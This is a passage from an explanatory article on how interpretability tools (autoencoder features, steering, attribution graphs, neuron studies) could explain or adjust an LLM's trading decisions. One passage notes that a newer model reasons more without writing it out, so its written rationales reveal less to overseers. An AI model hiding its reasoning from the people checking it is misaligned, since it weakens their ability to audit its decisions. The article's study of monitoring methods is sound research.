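In one experiment, Gemma had to choose between a fund tracking the S&P 500 and US government bonds. Raising a feature for caution moved the probability smoothly towards bonds. Telling the model in the prompt to be 10%, 20% or 30% more risk-averse moved it in jumps, and a test with GPT-5.5 also produced jumps. The instruction also changed other topics inside Gemma, the most affected of them by about half as much as risk aversion.

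These side effects could make a decision worse. Chen and colleagues offered the model two projects, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million, with identical risk, so caution should not have affected the choice. With steering, the model always chose the better project. As the written instruction grew stronger, the model eventually chose the worse one. A fund that adds "be more cautious" to its prompt in a falling market might therefore also impair the model's judgement of what assets are worth. The comparison of side effects is partly biased towards steering, however, because the researchers changed one feature directly and then used the same set of features to look for other changes.

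The result most relevant to a crisis concerns 2008. Professional forecasters expected the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills to fall, but the model predicted a rise. When the researchers described a housing crisis and asked for a reason, the model's explanation was that nervous investors would rush into Treasury bills and push up their rates. This is backwards, because strong demand raises a bill's price and lowers its rate. Strengthening a feature labelled "quantitative easing" corrected the forecast, and the new explanation included the fact that central banks cut rates in a downturn.

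Quantitative easing means that a central bank buys bonds, so the label fits the feature's effect only loosely. The researchers also knew what had happened in 2008 when they chose which feature to raise, while a fund facing a new crisis would have to decide which concept the model was neglecting before it knew how the crisis would turn out. The researchers applied the same adjustment to every article in the sample, and the forecasts followed the professionals' revisions closely. But the sample ends just before 2022, when central banks raised rates sharply to fight inflation.

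Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the model's optimism. It classified about 2.1 million overnight Reuters alerts from 2015 to 2024 as good or bad news for a company's shares. The share it called good depended on how they tried to change its mood:

| Setting | Steering | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| −30 | 64.2% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| 30 | 70.2% | 84.8% |
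| 100 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

The settings are on different scales, so −30 in one column does not equal −30 in the other. But even the mildest negative instruction made the model call almost everything bad news, so a fund could not use its output. A simulated portfolio that bought on good news and sold short on bad news had a Sharpe ratio of 4.24 with the unmodified model. The ratio rose to 4.51 with downward steering, and fell to 0.28 and 1.67 at the two extremes of the written instruction.

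Few real funds come close to such ratios, and the model's training data may have included many of the outcomes. The researchers argue that this exposure can't explain the gap between versions of the same model, provided that steering doesn't change how much the model relies on memory.

### Labelled features as inputs to a simpler model

A fund can also use the features without relying on the language model's own forecasts. Chen and colleagues fed them into a conventional regression that predicted whether a share would rise. An equally weighted portfolio based on these predictions had a Sharpe ratio of 5.22 when the regression used all 7,278 features, and 3.67 when it used the model's ordinary hidden states. The accuracy of individual predictions barely differed, at 51.45% and 50.90%. Of the ten most influential features, four were about the wider economy, four about financial markets and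 two about corporate finance.

The full formula has 7,278 terms, too many for anyone to read. A manager could review the 50-term version, which still scored 3.84. Unlike the full version, however, the shorter one benefited in the portfolio's early years from information about later years, because the researchers chose its 50 features by averaging over the training data for all years.

*SAE-FiRE* (2025) similarly uses selected features from earnings calls to predict whether profits will surprise investors. Tatsat and Shater apply sparse autoencoders to trading, sentiment, bias and false statements by models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) examines a network with a different design from most LLMs, and suggests that features in such a network may track market phases or patterns over time instead of the meanings of words. None of these studies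 traces an order from an LLM agent trading with real money.

### Following a chain of concepts

A full explanation of a trading order would have to show how one concept in the model leads to the next. Anthropic (2025) published a method that finds features and then maps how they affect one another in an attribution graph, where each arrow shows how much one feature raises or lowers another.

When Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". The researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". A similar graph could distinguish the two imaginary models that sell Halden for different reasons, by showing whether features for the recall led to features for repair costs or for selling by other investors.

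The method gave Anthropic's researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports that each graph took a few hours of work, even for prompts of a few dozen words. At three hours each, explaining 200 orders a day would take 600 hours of work, and an agent's prompt can be thousands of words long. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method, as Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe, and AI agents can now do some of the work of reading the graphs.

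Sparse autoencoders have disappointed in some practical tasks. Probes, which are classifiers trained directly on a model's hidden states, sometimes do better at detecting false statements, harmful intent and personal data, according to the notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with staff of the interpretability company Goodfire. Google DeepMind's team found the same for harmful requests in early 2025, and the autoencoder's disadvantage was larger on unfamiliar kinds of data. By December, the team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific problems, as it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A fund that only wants to flag risky orders may also do better with a probe.

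The labels may be part of the problem. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that when labels were chosen differently, steering with autoencoder features worked about as well as a light form of retraining. Steering had done much worse with the standard labels.

### The case for reading neurons directly

Autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, apparently because both contain a V shape. Counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as one function.

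*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the main feed-forward layers of a newer Qwen model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. But the comparison was with random text, and a recipe is much easier to distinguish from an article about a product recall than an article about a profit warning is.

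Other groups reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as compact a description as autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

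In a second article, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons could steer open models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

Knowing what each neuron does is not enough to explain why a model sold, because so many are involved. Even after Tigges and colleagues removed the weak activations, 320 neurons remained in each layer for each token, which would total 12,800 per token over 40 layers. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

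Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that current understanding covers less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings, according to Newsroom America's (2026) report on Cammarata's essay. That figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, because someone could describe most of a model's parts and still be unable to explain most of what it does.

### What a trading firm can do with these methods

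Except for Shapley values, these methods, like probes, need access to a model's internal values, so customers who rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't use them. The vendors can examine their own models, and they have growing reasons to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models do more of their reasoning this way, a risk manager will learn less from a written rationale. But a vendor's study wouldn't necessarily cover a fund's prompts, and the fund would have to accept the results without being able to check them.

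A firm that runs an open model could list the features that contributed most to an important order, switch off the largest and run the model again. Suppose the probability of selling Halden falls from 50% to 25% without a "repair costs" feature. That would be good evidence that the order depended on that feature. If the probability stayed at 50% without an equally active "lawsuits" feature, that would be weaker evidence that lawsuits played no part, because the model may have a backup route for the same information. Steering the model permanently, for example to make it less optimistic, would amount to putting a new model into use, so the firm would need to test it again.

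The labels will also be incomplete. Chen and colleagues kept about one feature in eighteen, and something outside their 46 topics could cause a trading order without appearing in the scan. A model may also respond to an article's tone or the sequence of its facts, which no list of economic topics includes.

A feature's label may stop fitting in an unfamiliar market. Suppose a feature called "flight to safety" is active when frightened investors sell shares and buy government bonds. In March 2020, frightened investors sold both. The feature might still respond to words such as "panic" and make the model buy bonds, or it might respond to the falling bond prices and switch off. Researchers couldn't tell which from its label, because the label comes from ordinary crises. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a similar point about the neuron studies.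 Researchers should test their explanations on unusual text, including patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and check that an explanation predicts behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

A fund can run a small version of this test before a crisis by writing news for an invented day when shares and bonds fall together, raising the "flight to safety" feature, and comparing the effect with that on an ordinary bad day. It could also monitor the autoencoder's reconstruction error, because a sudden rise would mean the features were leaving out more of the hidden state than usual. A low error would be less informative, because an autoencoder can rebuild a hidden state accurately even when the features' labels no longer fit.
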